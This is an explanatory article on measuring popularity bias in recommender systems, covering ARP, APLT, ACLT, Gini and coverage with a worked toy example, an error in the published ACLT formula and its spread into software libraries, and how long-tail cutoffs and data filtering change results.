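# Popularity fairness in recommender systems: measuring how often less popular items are recommended

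## What popularity fairness measures count

A recommender system is software that gives each user a small selection of items, such as films, songs, courses, products or posts, from a catalogue too large to browse. These systems influence much of what people watch, hear and buy. Recommendations drove about 80 per cent of the 97 billion hours people watched on Netflix in the first half of 2026, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026).

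Recommender systems tend to favour items that many people have already chosen. Much of the research on this tendency, called popularity bias, treats it as a question of whether less popular items, and the people who make or like them, get a fair share of the recommendations. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 123 papers and found a wide variety of measures, almost all applied to stored data, with very few field tests or studies of real users. Most of the measures compare how many past users an item has with how many people it is recommended to.

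### From past interactions to a top-k list

A recommender learns from a record of what users did. The record includes explicit feedback, such as star ratings or "likes", and implicit feedback, such as clicks, plays or purchases, from which the system infers preferences. The record can be laid out as a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a mark wherever a user interacted with an item. An item's popularity is the number of marks in its column. Most of the table is blank. In MovieLens 1M, a widely used set of a million film ratings, fewer than 5 per cent of the cells hold a rating.

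The system gives each blank cell a score. A common method, matrix factorisation, describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and adjusts those numbers until multiplying a user's list by an item's list roughly reproduces the known cells. The same multiplication then scores the blank cells. Other methods average the choices of similar users, or look for items similar to those the user has chosen before. Whatever the method, the system sorts the items by score for each user, usually leaves out what the user already knows, and shows the k highest. These items form the top-k list, where k is typically between 1 and 20, according to the doctoral thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026). An item in place k + 1 is not shown, however close its score is to that of the item above it.

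Large platforms cannot score billions of items for every visit, so they choose recommendations in three stages, which *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes as typical. A fast first pass retrieves a small set of candidates, and a more complex model ranks them by expected clicks or viewing time. Re-ranking then reorders the results for other aims such as diversity, fairness or revenue. Many remedies for popularity bias work during re-ranking because this avoids changing the ranking model.

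Academic researchers rarely have access to a running platform, so they usually evaluate recommenders offline. They train a recommender on one part of a stored record of user interactions and check its lists against the part they held back. This method is inexpensive and repeatable, but it usually counts an item as unwanted if the user has no recorded interaction with it, though the user may never have come across it. This assumption disadvantages less popular items most.

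### Why interactions pile up on few items

Some of the imbalance would exist without recommenders, because products differ in price, quality and advertising, and some songs appeal to more people than others. *Music streams grew by almost 10% to 5.1 trillion in 2025* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the data company Luminate counted 5.1 trillion music streams in 2025, spread over 253 million tracks. Luminate regards about 541,000 of those tracks, or 0.2 per cent, as the "backbone" of global streaming. At the other end, 88 per cent of tracks had 1,000 plays or fewer, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks*. Researchers call the popular part of such a catalogue the head and the rest the long tail. Each study picks its own cutoff, and the choice can change the result.

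A recommender trained on data skewed towards popular items can produce recommendations that are even more skewed. In *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a matrix factorisation model on data from Douban, a Chinese review site. The most popular 20 per cent of items had 86.3 per cent of the interactions in the data but filled over 99.7 per cent of the model's recommendation slots. Just 0.6 per cent of items filled more than 63 per cent of the slots.

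Lin and colleagues explain why recommenders favour popular items by breaking each model's table of predicted scores into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. Across three models and three datasets, the strongest pattern nearly matched item popularity (a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match). The weaker patterns carry individual taste. A model that describes each user with only a few numbers can capture few of these patterns. It also learns the strongest pattern first, and training tends to stop before it has learned the others as well. When the researchers gave the model fewer numbers per user on the MovieLens data, its recommendations shifted further towards popular films.

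Aridor and colleagues, all at Netflix, argue that a title with few plays gives a weak signal about who would like it, so the system falls back on titles that most people like. If that is right, better algorithms should reduce the bias, because they extract more from the same data. The researchers compared a frozen version of Netflix's recommender with the continually updated one on 8.5 million subscribers between February and April 2025. The updates moved recommendations away from the top 5 per cent of titles and towards moderately popular ones, but the least popular half of the catalogue gained very little. So the amplification in Lin and colleagues' example is not a fixed property of recommenders, though a lack of data still seems to limit how often they recommend the least popular titles.

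### How recommendations feed back into the data

Recommendations change the data that a recommender is later trained on, which creates a feedback loop. A popular item gets a high score, so it appears on many lists. Some of the people who see it choose it, especially when it is near the top. Each choice is added to the item's record, and the next round of training uses the longer record. An item that nobody sees gains no choices, so the system gets no evidence that anyone would have liked it.

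Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated the feedback loop on MovieLens 1M. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, let simulated users pick from their recommendation lists, and added the picks to the data. With all three algorithms they tested, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round, and the share of the catalogue recommended to at least one user fell. However, the simulated users found new films only through the recommender, which makes the loop stronger than it would be in practice.

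Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, relaxed that assumption. They varied the share of choices that users took from the recommendations, from none to all, and retrained eight recommenders every month over two simulated years of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening. On the Amazon data, concentration generally rose with reliance on recommendations. For one model, the Gini index of purchases, an inequality measure that runs from 0 towards 1, rose from 0.71 with no reliance to 0.95 with full reliance. On Last.fm the changes were small, and one simple method, which recommends items similar to those a user already has, spread listening more widely than the others. So the loop can concentrate demand, but how much depends on the algorithm and the kind of item.

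Experiments with real customers are scarcer. Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe a field test at a North American online retailer, published in the 2010s, in which the recommender increased sales of niche items but increased sales of popular items more. The niche items' share of sales therefore fell even though their absolute sales rose. Whether the recommender helped or hurt niche items depends on whether one measures their absolute sales or their share.

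### Who may be harmed

The makers of less popular items have the most direct complaint, because musicians earn fewer royalties and sellers make fewer sales when the system doesn't show their items. These losses can also follow existing inequalities. For instance, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* that female artists are underrepresented in music, and that a recommender that favours established names reinforces this.

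Users with niche tastes may get poor recommendations and leave, which harms the platform. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Close to half of the users who mostly played less popular music dropped out (went 30 days without any activity), compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. The users who left had also tended to click on items lower down their lists, possibly because the top items did not suit them. This does not prove that poor recommendations drove them away, since people with unusual tastes may leave for other reasons, such as a limited catalogue.

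Popular items are a sensible choice for a new user the system knows nothing about, and a list of only obscure items can put people off. Klimashevskaia and colleagues also object to equating less popularity bias with more fairness. Some items are unpopular because few people like them, and recommending them more often is fairer only if there is a reason their makers deserve the attention.

### A toy example

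A catalogue of ten items can show what the measures do. Items A to J have 40, 20, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2 past interactions, 100 in all. The system then recommends two items to each of five new users, whose own choices are not among the 100. Their lists are AB, AB, AC, AF and BD.

An item's exposure is the number of lists it appears in. Some measures give extra weight to places near the top of a list, but here every place counts the same. A has an exposure of 4, B has 3, C, D and F have 1 each, and the other five items have 0. The exposures add up to 10 because there are five users with two slots each.

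### Three meanings of popularity bias

Researchers do not agree on how to define popularity bias. Schirmer and colleagues sort the existing measures by whether they describe how popular the recommended items are, how unevenly recommendation slots are spread across the catalogue, or how far the recommendations depart from a user's habits.

Under an absolute definition of popularity bias, a system is biased if it recommends items with many past interactions. In the toy example, the item in an average slot has 24.3 past interactions (four slots at 40, three at 20, and one each at 10, 8 and 5, divided by ten). The average item in the catalogue has 10, so the lists seem to favour popular items heavily. But a system that filled each slot by drawing an item at random in proportion to its past interactions would average 22.6, so the lists favour popular items only slightly more than the past interactions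 do. Some researchers call a system biased only if it recommends popular items more often than their popularity warrants, and they would use the second comparison.

**A few items take most of the slots.** Measures of this problem are based on exposure, regardless of how popular the items were beforehand. The simplest is catalogue coverage, the fraction of all items that appear on at least one list. Five of the ten items do, so coverage is 5/10 = 0.5. Coverage doesn't depend on how often each item appears, so it would still be 0.5 if A, B, C, D and F had each appeared twice.

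The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, does take account of it. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, give the form that applies to recommendations. Sort the n items from least to most exposed, and call the exposure of the item in place j Eⱼ. Then

Gini = [sum over j of (2j − n − 1) × Eⱼ] ÷ [n × total exposure]

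The weight 2j − n − 1 is the number of items below place j minus the number above it, so the top of the fraction adds up the gaps in exposure between all pairs of items. With ten items the weight is 2j − 11:

| Place j | Item | Past interactions | Exposure | Weight | Weight × exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | J | 2 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| 2 | I | 2 | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 3 | H | 3 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | G | 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
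| 5 | E | 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | F | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | D | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | C | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | B | 20 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 10 | A | 40 | 4 | 9 | 36 |

The last column adds up to 66, and n times the total exposure is 10 × 10 = 100, so the Gini index is 0.66. The order of items with equal exposure makes no difference. If the five recommended items had each appeared twice, the index would be 0.50. The same formula gives about 0.52 for the past interactions, so exposure in the lists is distributed more unequally than the interactions they were based on.

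The calculation should include items with no exposure. Leaving them out and comparing only the five recommended items would lower the index to 0.32, so a system could look fairer by never recommending half its catalogue. Papers differ on whether to include these items. The index also cannot always reach the top of its scale. With two slots per user, the highest possible score here is 0.80, which a system would get by recommending A and B to everyone.

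**More popular than the user's own history.** On this view, it is fine to show hits to someone who likes hits. The usual measure is popularity lift, which is the average popularity of the user's recommendations minus the average popularity of the user's past choices, divided by the latter. The five toy users are new and have no history, but suppose the one who got B and D had earlier chosen C and G. The recommendations average 14 interactions and the history averages 7, so the lift is (14 − 7)/7 = 1, which means the recommendations are twice as popular as the user's own choices. The lift is negative when a system recommends obscure items to someone with mainstream tastes.

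A system can pass this test and still concentrate exposure. If all five users had histories exactly as mainstream as their lists, each user's popularity lift would be zero, but the Gini index of exposure would still be 0.66. Replacing some recommendations of A and B with G, H or I would lower the index but give those users less popular items than they usually choose.

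## The share of less popular items in recommendation lists: films and consumer reviews, 2019

In *Managing Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems with Personalized Re-ranking*, Abdollahpouri, Burke and Mobasher (2019) used film ratings and consumer reviews to test two ways of re-ranking recommendation lists to include more of the less popular items. They judged the results with three measures of popularity bias that researchers still use. One measure was new, and its formula does not calculate what they said it would.

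### The data and the methods

The film ratings came from MovieLens 1M and the reviews from Epinions, a site where people rated products such as cars, books and software. Many Epinions users had rated only one product, so the researchers removed all users and items with fewer than 20 ratings. This hardly changed MovieLens, which kept 995,492 ratings of 3,043 films by 6,040 people. Epinions shrank from 664,824 ratings to 220,117 and from 139,736 products to 5,195, so the "long tail" in its results excludes the least-rated 96 per cent of products. Even then, users had rated only 0.5 per cent of the possible user-product pairs on Epinions, against 5.4 per cent on MovieLens.

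The researchers defined the head as the most popular items that together hold 80 per cent of the ratings. A film needed more than 506 ratings to be in the head, and an Epinions product needed more than 73.

RankALS, a form of matrix factorisation trained to reproduce how much higher a user rated one item than another, first ranked 100 items for each user. The re-ranking method then picked ten of them, one at a time. Each candidate's score combined RankALS's prediction with a bonus for belonging to a group (head or long tail) that the list still lacked. The bonus was larger if the user had often chosen items from that group. A setting called λ controlled how much the bonus counted.

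Of the two re-ranking methods, Binary removes the long-tail bonus once the list contains one long-tail item, so it rarely adds more than one. Smooth reduces the bonus gradually as the long tail's share of the list grows, so it can add several.

The researchers compared both methods with plain RankALS and with LT-Reg, a regularised model from their earlier work. LT-Reg adds a penalty during training that pushes the lists towards equal numbers of head and long-tail items. LT-Reg works only with matrix factorisation, whereas re-ranking works on any ranked list.

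To see how much the changes reduced ranking accuracy, the researchers measured NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). Each of the user's held-back choices that appears in place j of the list adds 1/log₂(j + 1) to the total, which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. Dividing the total by the best possible total gives a score from 0 to 1.

### ARP and APLT

Average recommendation popularity (ARP) is the mean popularity of the items in a user's list, averaged over users:

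ARP = (1 ÷ number of users) × sum over users of [total past interactions of the items in the user's list ÷ length of the list]

The average recommendation popularity (ARP) of the lists in the toy example (AB, AB, AC, AF and BD) is 24.3, as shown in the previous section. A lower ARP means that the recommended items are less popular. One advantage of ARP is that it needs no cutoff for the long tail.

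The average percentage of long-tail items (APLT) does need a cutoff:

APLT = (1 ÷ number of users) × sum over users of [long-tail items in the user's list ÷ length of the list]

If A and B are the head, half the items in each of the lists AC, AF and BD are long-tail and the other two lists have none, so APLT is (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.3. Under the 80 per cent rule, the head would be A to E and APLT would drop to 0.1.

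### What the ACLT formula counts

Abdollahpouri and colleagues saw that APLT could be high even if every user got the same few long-tail items. They therefore introduced the average coverage of long-tail items (ACLT), which they described as measuring "what fraction of the long-tail items the recommender has covered". This is the formula they printed:

ACLT = (1 ÷ number of users) × sum over users of [long-tail items in the user's list]

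This is the APLT formula without the division by the length of the list. When every list has k items, ACLT is simply k times APLT. In the toy example it is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, or 0.6 long-tail items per list. The fraction that the researchers described needs a different calculation:

Long-tail coverage = different long-tail items that appear on at least one list ÷ all long-tail items

The toy lists contain three of the eight long-tail items (C, D and F), so coverage is 3/8 = 0.375. Changing the lists shows how far apart the measures can be:

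| Lists for the five users | ARP | APLT | ACLT as printed | Long-tail coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB, AB, AC, AF, BD | 24.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| AB, AB, AC, AC, BC | 25.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.125 |
| CD for everyone | 9.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |

In the second row, C replaces D and F. Coverage falls by two thirds, but APLT and ACLT stay the same. In the third row, ACLT is 2.0, although a fraction of the long tail cannot exceed 1.

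Abdollahpouri, Burke and Mobasher had printed a correct coverage formula a year earlier, in *Popularity-Aware Item Weighting for Long-Tail Recommendation* (2018). They gave less popular items extra weight in the ranking and compared RankALS with BPR, a method that learns only which of two items a user prefers. At the strongest weighting, long-tail films filled about 20 per cent of the MovieLens slots under both methods. BPR covered 49.7 per cent of the long tail and RankALS only 1.4 per cent, which suggests that RankALS recommended the same few obscure films to many people. On Epinions, long-tail items filled about 30 per cent of the slots under both methods, but BPR covered 65.7 per cent of the long tail and RankALS 0.8 per cent.

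RankALS also generated the 2019 lists. The researchers had good reason to want a coverage measure for them, but the printed formula could not have detected the problem.

### What re-ranking changed

Both re-ranking methods put more long-tail items on the lists than LT-Reg did for the same loss of accuracy. Binary and Smooth performed about equally on Epinions, while Smooth did better on MovieLens. ARP differed little between the methods, particularly on MovieLens, even though APLT and ACLT differed widely. Abdollahpouri and colleagues concluded that ARP alone is a poor measure of long-tail recommendation.

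A follow-up on the same data puts numbers on this. Abdollahpouri and Burke (2019), in *Reducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation Over Time*, split the test users into 50 groups and let two new versions of the re-ranking methods take account of what earlier groups had received. They also replaced ACLT with a true coverage ratio. The table shows the results for four of their six methods, with coverage averaged over the 50 groups:

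| Method | MovieLens ARP | MovieLens long-tail coverage | Epinions ARP | Epinions long-tail coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankALS alone | 1,844 | 0.06% | 549 | 0.00% |
| Regularised model | 1,831 | 0.31% | 447 | 0.17% |
| Smooth | 1,827 | 0.80% | 540 | 0.31% |
| Smooth, with memory of earlier groups | 1,820 | 1.53% | 542 | 0.34% |

On MovieLens, ARP differed by little more than 1 per cent between the methods, while coverage differed by a factor of about 26. On Epinions, the regularised model had by far the best ARP, but both versions of Smooth covered more of the long tail. Abdollahpouri and Burke found that the regularised model promoted the same few long-tail products repeatedly. It was also less accurate, with an NDCG on Epinions of 0.024 against 0.030 for RankALS alone.

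The best-known trade-off from the original experiment is harder to interpret. According to Abdollahpouri and colleagues, re-ranking could expose about 15 per cent of the Epinions long tail with a 10 per cent loss of NDCG, while on MovieLens it achieved a similar or larger gain with a 0.2 per cent loss. RankALS alone had exposed almost none of the long tail on either dataset.

The meaning of the 15 per cent, a value of ACLT, depends on how the researchers calculated ACLT. By the printed formula, it would mean 0.15 long-tail items per list. About one list in seven would contain a long-tail product, and such products would fill 1.5 per cent of all slots. For 8,144 users, that is about 1,200 slots, which could in principle all hold the same product. If the researchers' code instead calculated the fraction they described, 15 per cent of the long-tail products were recommended to at least one user.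 Their remark that Smooth's advantage on MovieLens was particularly strong in ACLT suggests the second reading, because under the printed formula ACLT is always ten times APLT and the relative advantage would be identical in both.

The losses in accuracy on the two datasets also differ less in absolute terms than in percentages. In the follow-up, RankALS alone had an NDCG of 0.262 on MovieLens and 0.030 on Epinions. If the losses are relative to such scores, 10 per cent on Epinions is about 0.003 and 0.2 per cent on MovieLens is about 0.0005, so the loss on Epinions is about six times as large, rather than fifty times.

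Abdollahpouri and colleagues attribute the greater loss of accuracy to sparse data, which makes it hard to find even one good long-tail item to promote. Abdollahpouri and Burke add that few long-tail products on Epinions had an average rating above 3, so RankALS put very few of them among its 100 candidates. Re-ranking can only recommend items from these candidates.

These results don't show how users would feel about the new lists. Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe two small user studies. In a 2011 study, 20 participants found recommendations less useful after even a slight shift towards less popular items. But in a 2012 study, 50 people rated films from several recommenders, and the one designed to recommend less popular items scored well on novelty and still matched their preferences.

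### Who copied the formula and who corrected it

*Incorporating System-Level Objectives into Recommender Systems* (Abdollahpouri, 2019) repeated the ACLT description and formula unchanged. A month later, Abdollahpouri and Burke corrected the measure in a follow-up but made a similar mistake. They wrote that their cumulative version of coverage was not a sum of the separate groups' values, but the formula they printed is such a sum, so it counts an item again each time a new group receives it. Abdollahpouri's dissertation, *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020), defines catalogue coverage correctly, by pooling all the lists and counting each item once.

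Elliot, an open-source library for comparing recommenders, still includes the original formula. Anelli and Pomo reproduce it in *Source code for elliot.evaluation.metrics.bias.aclt.aclt* and cite the 2019 paper. Their code counts the long-tail items in each user's list and averages the counts, so it does not check whether two users received the same item. Elliot's *Bias* documentation page gives the formula for APLT under the label ACLT.

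WarpRec, another library, contains the same mistake. Its *Bias* page describes ACLT as "the proportion of long-tail items recommended across all users", but the formula below that sentence gives the average number of these items per list. The APLT formula on the same page differs only in that it also divides by k. When lists are of equal length, the two measures from either library therefore give the same result on different scales.

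### Which measures researchers use

In their review of 123 papers, Klimashevskaia and colleagues found that ARP and the Gini index were the most common measures of popularity bias. Catalogue coverage was also used frequently, and researchers often chose APLT and ACLT to promote the long tail. They class ACLT as a coverage measure. Many other measures appeared in only one paper. Even ARP values are hard to compare across papers, because some researchers use raw interaction counts and others rescale them first.

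Recent work still relies on ARP and APLT. Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, gave ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, both much older than today's models, the names of items that a user liked and asked for 50 recommendations. They compared the top ten with those of conventional recommenders on books, music and films. Four of the results for a catalogue of 2,234 books show why neither measure is enough alone:

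| Recommender | APLT | ARP | Books recommended at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.242 | 40.0 | 1,004 |
| NeuMF (neural network trained on user choices) | 0.244 | 16.0 | 1,563 |
| ItemKNN (books chosen by the same users) | 0.597 | 25.0 | 2,141 |
| AttributeItemKNN (books with similar genre or author) | 0.588 | 7.2 | 1,510 |

ChatGPT-4 and NeuMF gave long-tail books the same share of slots, but ChatGPT-4's ARP was two and a half times as high, mostly because it filled the other slots with much more popular books. ItemKNN had a higher ARP than AttributeItemKNN but recommended about 600 more books.

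Di Palma and colleagues spell out APLT as "Average Popularity of Long-Tail Items", which is a different quantity, and once interpret it as coverage of the long tail. They also conclude that ChatGPT-4 favours popular items less than ChatGPT-3.5. This is true for books, but ChatGPT-4 had the higher ARP on music and films.

Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs*, measured coverage correctly because they used the formula from the 2018 paper. They asked language models for ten recommendations per user and treated the least popular 80 per cent of items as the long tail. With a plain request, Qwen-max's recommendations covered 1.3 per cent of the long tail on a set of 20 million film ratings. When the prompt also explained which users preferred popular or niche films, coverage rose to 6.2 per cent. On a set of book ratings, the same change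 raised coverage from 69.6 to 81.8 per cent.

Coverage depends on how many lists there are for each long-tail item, and it can only rise as more users receive recommendations, so the gap between films and books does not show that Qwen-max is less biased about books. In the toy example, the first three users' lists cover one of the eight long-tail items, and all five users' lists cover three. The percentages in Abdollahpouri and Burke's follow-up are small partly for the same reason, since each is for only a fiftieth of the test users.

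Reporting several measures together can reveal changes that a single measure would miss. *Sensory-Aware Sequential Recommendation via Review-Distilled Representations* (2026) describes a method that re-ranks lists using information from reviews. The method lowered the average long-tail share of the top ten from 14.2 to 11.2 per cent, reduced catalogue coverage and made exposure more unequal. The researchers found that exposure had moved towards items of middling popularity rather than the biggest hits, a shift that a measure splitting the catalogue in two cannot show.

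More accurate predictions for long-tail items do not guarantee that a system will recommend a wider range of items. In *Fusion and Alignment Enhancement with Large Language Models for Tail-item Sequential Recommendation* (2026), two existing methods improved these predictions but did little to widen the range.

One weakness of coverage is that an item counts as covered even if the only person who sees it has no interest in it. *ReSID* (November 2026), a paper on retrieving long-tail items, therefore reports both exposure coverage, which is another name for catalogue coverage, and effective coverage. Effective coverage includes only items that test users are known to have chosen, and measures the fraction of these that the system recommended at least once to someone who chose them. Recommending obscure items at random could raise a system's exposure coverage but would do little to raise its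 effective coverage.

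## Where "less popular" begins: one film dataset under several cutoffs

APLT (the average share of each list taken by long-tail items) depends on where the long tail begins, and researchers draw that line in different places even on the same data. One example is MovieLens 1M, which contains about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. The 2019 experiment counted films with more than 506 ratings as the head, and RankALS recommended almost no long-tail films. Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues ran RankALS on the same dataset in *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), but put only 111 films in the head. Those films filled more than 64 per cent of the slots, leaving up to 36 per cent for the long tail. The two studies prepared the data slightly differently, but most of the difference in results probably comes from the cutoff.

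### A share of the films or a share of the ratings

Some researchers put a fixed share of the items in the head. *Tail-Aware Data Augmentation for Long-Tail Sequential Recommendation* (2026) uses the top 20 per cent, citing the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that 20 per cent of causes produce 80 per cent of effects. *Potential Factors Leading to Popularity Unfairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) divides the MovieLens films into the most popular 20 per cent (about 741 films), the least popular 20 per cent and the 60 per cent in between. *TailSpec-EASE* (Shen, 2026) splits a reduced version of the dataset into the top 20 per cent (449 films), the next 30 per cent (674) and the bottom half (1,126).

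Other researchers set the cutoff by share of ratings, counting down from the most popular film until the films together hold that share. The cutoff is 80 per cent in Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2019) and in *Not All Branches Are Equal* (2026), which calls this standard practice. In *Connecting User and Item Perspectives in Popularity Debiasing for Collaborative Recommendation*, Boratto, Fenu and Marras (2020) ended the head at 50 per cent and a middle group at 75 per cent. Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2021) gave the head 20 per cent of the ratings, the middle 60 per cent and the tail 20 per cent. *Potential Factors* uses the same percentages, but of films rather than ratings, so its head has 741 films instead of 111.

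In the toy example, where items A to J have 40, 20, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2 past interactions and the lists are AB, AB, AC, AF and BD, these rules give three different values of APLT:

| Rule for the head | Used by | Head | APLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest items holding 20% of interactions | Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2021) | A | 0.6 |
| Top 20% of items | *Tail-Aware Data Augmentation*, *Potential Factors*, Shen | A, B | 0.3 |
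| Fewest items holding 50% of interactions | Boratto and colleagues | A, B | 0.3 |
| Fewest items holding 80% of interactions | Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2019), *Not All Branches Are Equal* | A to E | 0.1 |

If the head is only item A, six of the ten slots hold long-tail items. Under the 80 per cent rule, the head must also include B to E, because A to D account for only 78 of the 100 interactions. Only F's slot then holds a long-tail item.

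The 80 per cent rule also produces long tails of different sizes. The long tail is more than half of the catalogue in the public datasets used in *ReSID*, and 88.5 per cent of a company's catalogue of 4.17 million items.

The 2019 threshold of 506 ratings is hard to reconcile with the 80 per cent rule. According to the doctoral thesis *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012), about 70 per cent of the films in MovieLens 1M had fewer ratings than the average of 243, and these films received about 20 per cent of the ratings. The average over all the ratings is 270, so the thesis probably used a subset, but either average is only about half of 506. Films with more than 506 ratings must therefore have received less than 80 per cent of the ratings. If the researchers did use 506 as the threshold, their long tail received more than a fifth of all ratings, and RankALS still almost never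 recommended films from it.

### Two groups or three

A single cutoff puts a film just below the head in the same group as a film that hardly anyone has seen. Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2021) used three groups (head, middle and tail) to compare several remedies for popularity bias. FA\*IR, which promotes a "protected" group of items, here everything outside the 111-film head, added middle films to the lists but almost no tail films, even for users with niche tastes. The re-ranking method from the 2019 experiment did add tail films, as did Discrepancy Minimization, which tries to increase the number of different items recommended, but both mostly replaced middle films rather than hits.

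With only two groups, the comparison would depend on which group included the middle films. If they counted as long tail, FA\*IR would look successful, and replacing a middle film with a tail film would not change APLT. If they counted as head, FA\*IR would seem to have achieved almost nothing, while the other two methods would look successful even though the hits kept their recommendation slots.

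Sorting items into low, medium and high popularity still hides changes within each group. Schirmer and colleagues raise this objection to a measure that uses these three groups to compare each user's recommendations with their past choices. If every recommended item is more popular than the user's usual choices but falls in the same group, the measure shows no difference.

### What filtering removes first

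Researchers usually filter a dataset before they divide it. The most common method, according to the survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), is iterative k-core filtering, which removes users and items with fewer than k interactions. Each removal lowers the counts of other users or items, so the filtering repeats until every remaining user and item has at least k.

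MovieLens 1M has a different size in almost every study. *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (2022), a comparison of recommendation methods, keeps about three quarters of the films, and Shen keeps about three fifths. The last column shows how many films a "top 20 per cent" head would contain:

| Study | Filter | Films | Ratings | Top 20% of films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2021) | None | 3,706 | 1,000,209 | 741 |
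| Schirmer and colleagues | At least 5 ratings | 3,416 | 999,611 | 683 |
| Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2019) | At least 20 ratings | 3,043 | 995,492 | 609 |
| *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* | 10-core, on converted ratings | 2,810 | 571,531 | 562 |
| Shen | 10-core, ratings of 4 or more, films with extra data only | 2,249 | 374,142 | 449 |

The 2019 filter removed 663 films (18 per cent) but only 4,717 ratings, about seven per film. A head defined by its share of ratings would hardly change, but one defined by its share of films would lose 132 films. The film in 700th place, for example, would move from the head to the long tail even though its number of ratings stayed the same.

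Filtering had a much larger effect on Epinions, where it removed 96 per cent of the products before any measurement. Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2019) call the removed items the "distant tail" and suggest recommending them with methods that use item descriptions, because they have too few ratings to compare users reliably. This restriction is sensible for testing an algorithm that learns only from ratings, but it changes what "long tail" means. The average product in the full dataset had fewer than five ratings, while every product left after filtering had at least 20. A "top 20 per cent" rule applied to the full catalogue would put about 27,900 products in the head, almost certainly including all 5,195 left after filtering, even those the experiment treated as long tail.

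Filtering can also remove most of the interactions. In *Hidden Author Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022), thresholds taken from an earlier study of popularity bias cut the data from 222,496 books to 5,504 and from about 1.02 million ratings to 86,356.

The released MovieLens dataset contains only users with at least 20 ratings, and the website asked new users to rate at least 20 films before it made recommendations. Klimashevskaia and colleagues point out that in online shops, a large fraction of users and items may have only one or a few interactions, and some items may have none, so popularity there may be even more skewed than in the datasets that academics use.

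Readers often can't tell from a published paper what data was removed. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025) cites a review in which 44 per cent of studies gave no details of how they prepared their data. Even a stated threshold can be ambiguous. *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022) removed users and items with fewer than five interactions from three datasets, and on one Amazon dataset the number of remaining users differed by about 22,000 depending on whether users or items were removed first. Repeating both steps until nothing more is removed gives the same result in either order.

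### What counts towards popularity

Boratto and colleagues count every rating, even a low one, as a sign of interest, so a film that many people disliked is still popular. Shen counts only ratings of 4 or more, so the same film could fall into the tail.

Some researchers also rescale the counts. Dividing every count by the same number, such as the number of users, can greatly change the ARP (the average popularity of recommended items), but it does not change which items are in the head or which system has the lower ARP. For RankALS on MovieLens 1M, ARP was 1,844 in the 2019 follow-up experiment and 0.21 in the 2021 study.

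Taking logarithms of interaction counts can change how two systems rank on average popularity. Suppose one list contains A and J, with 40 and 2 past interactions, and another contains B and C, with 20 and 10. The raw averages are 21 and 15, so the list with A and J looks more popular. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 8.9 and 14.1, so the list with B and C looks more popular. The logarithmic version gives more weight to differences among obscure items. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) argues that a popularity measure should do this, because a small change in the tail matters more than the same change among the hits. The raw average is better if the concern is the dominance of a few hits, and the logarithmic version is better if the concern is the neglect of obscure items.

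### Popularity over time

*Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* (2022) points out that academic papers usually measure popularity by counting all the interactions in the training data. Popularity rankings on real platforms typically cover the past hour, week or month. On a dataset that spans years, a film that few people still watch can remain in the head. A new film starts in the long tail even if it is about to become a hit, and *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* notes that some tail items are new items that have not yet found their audience. Failing to recommend these items is a different problem from failing to recommend films that many people have had the chance to see.

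Popularity can shift quickly enough to affect results. *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2021) split three datasets into successive periods and calculated each item's share of interactions in each period. The shares differed more between periods that were further apart. In the company data used in *ReSID*, long-tail items had about 20 per cent of the earlier interactions but were the target of 37.6 per cent of test requests. Part of that difference may come from items that became more popular in the meantime.

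A recent count can also mean something different from an all-time count. *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil* (2021) found that items with more interactions overall tended to have higher average ratings in many datasets. But when popularity was measured by clicks in the previous six months, many items had lower ratings when they were more popular. The paper attributes this to people following the crowd to items they would not otherwise have chosen.

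Short periods leave little data for each item, which is a particular problem for less popular ones. *It Is Different When Items Are Older* (2021) tested methods for predicting which films people would rate in data like MovieLens. Methods that took time into account were generally more accurate than those that assumed a fixed pattern, so a film's age matters. However, the simple time-based popularity estimate did worst, probably because it had too few ratings.

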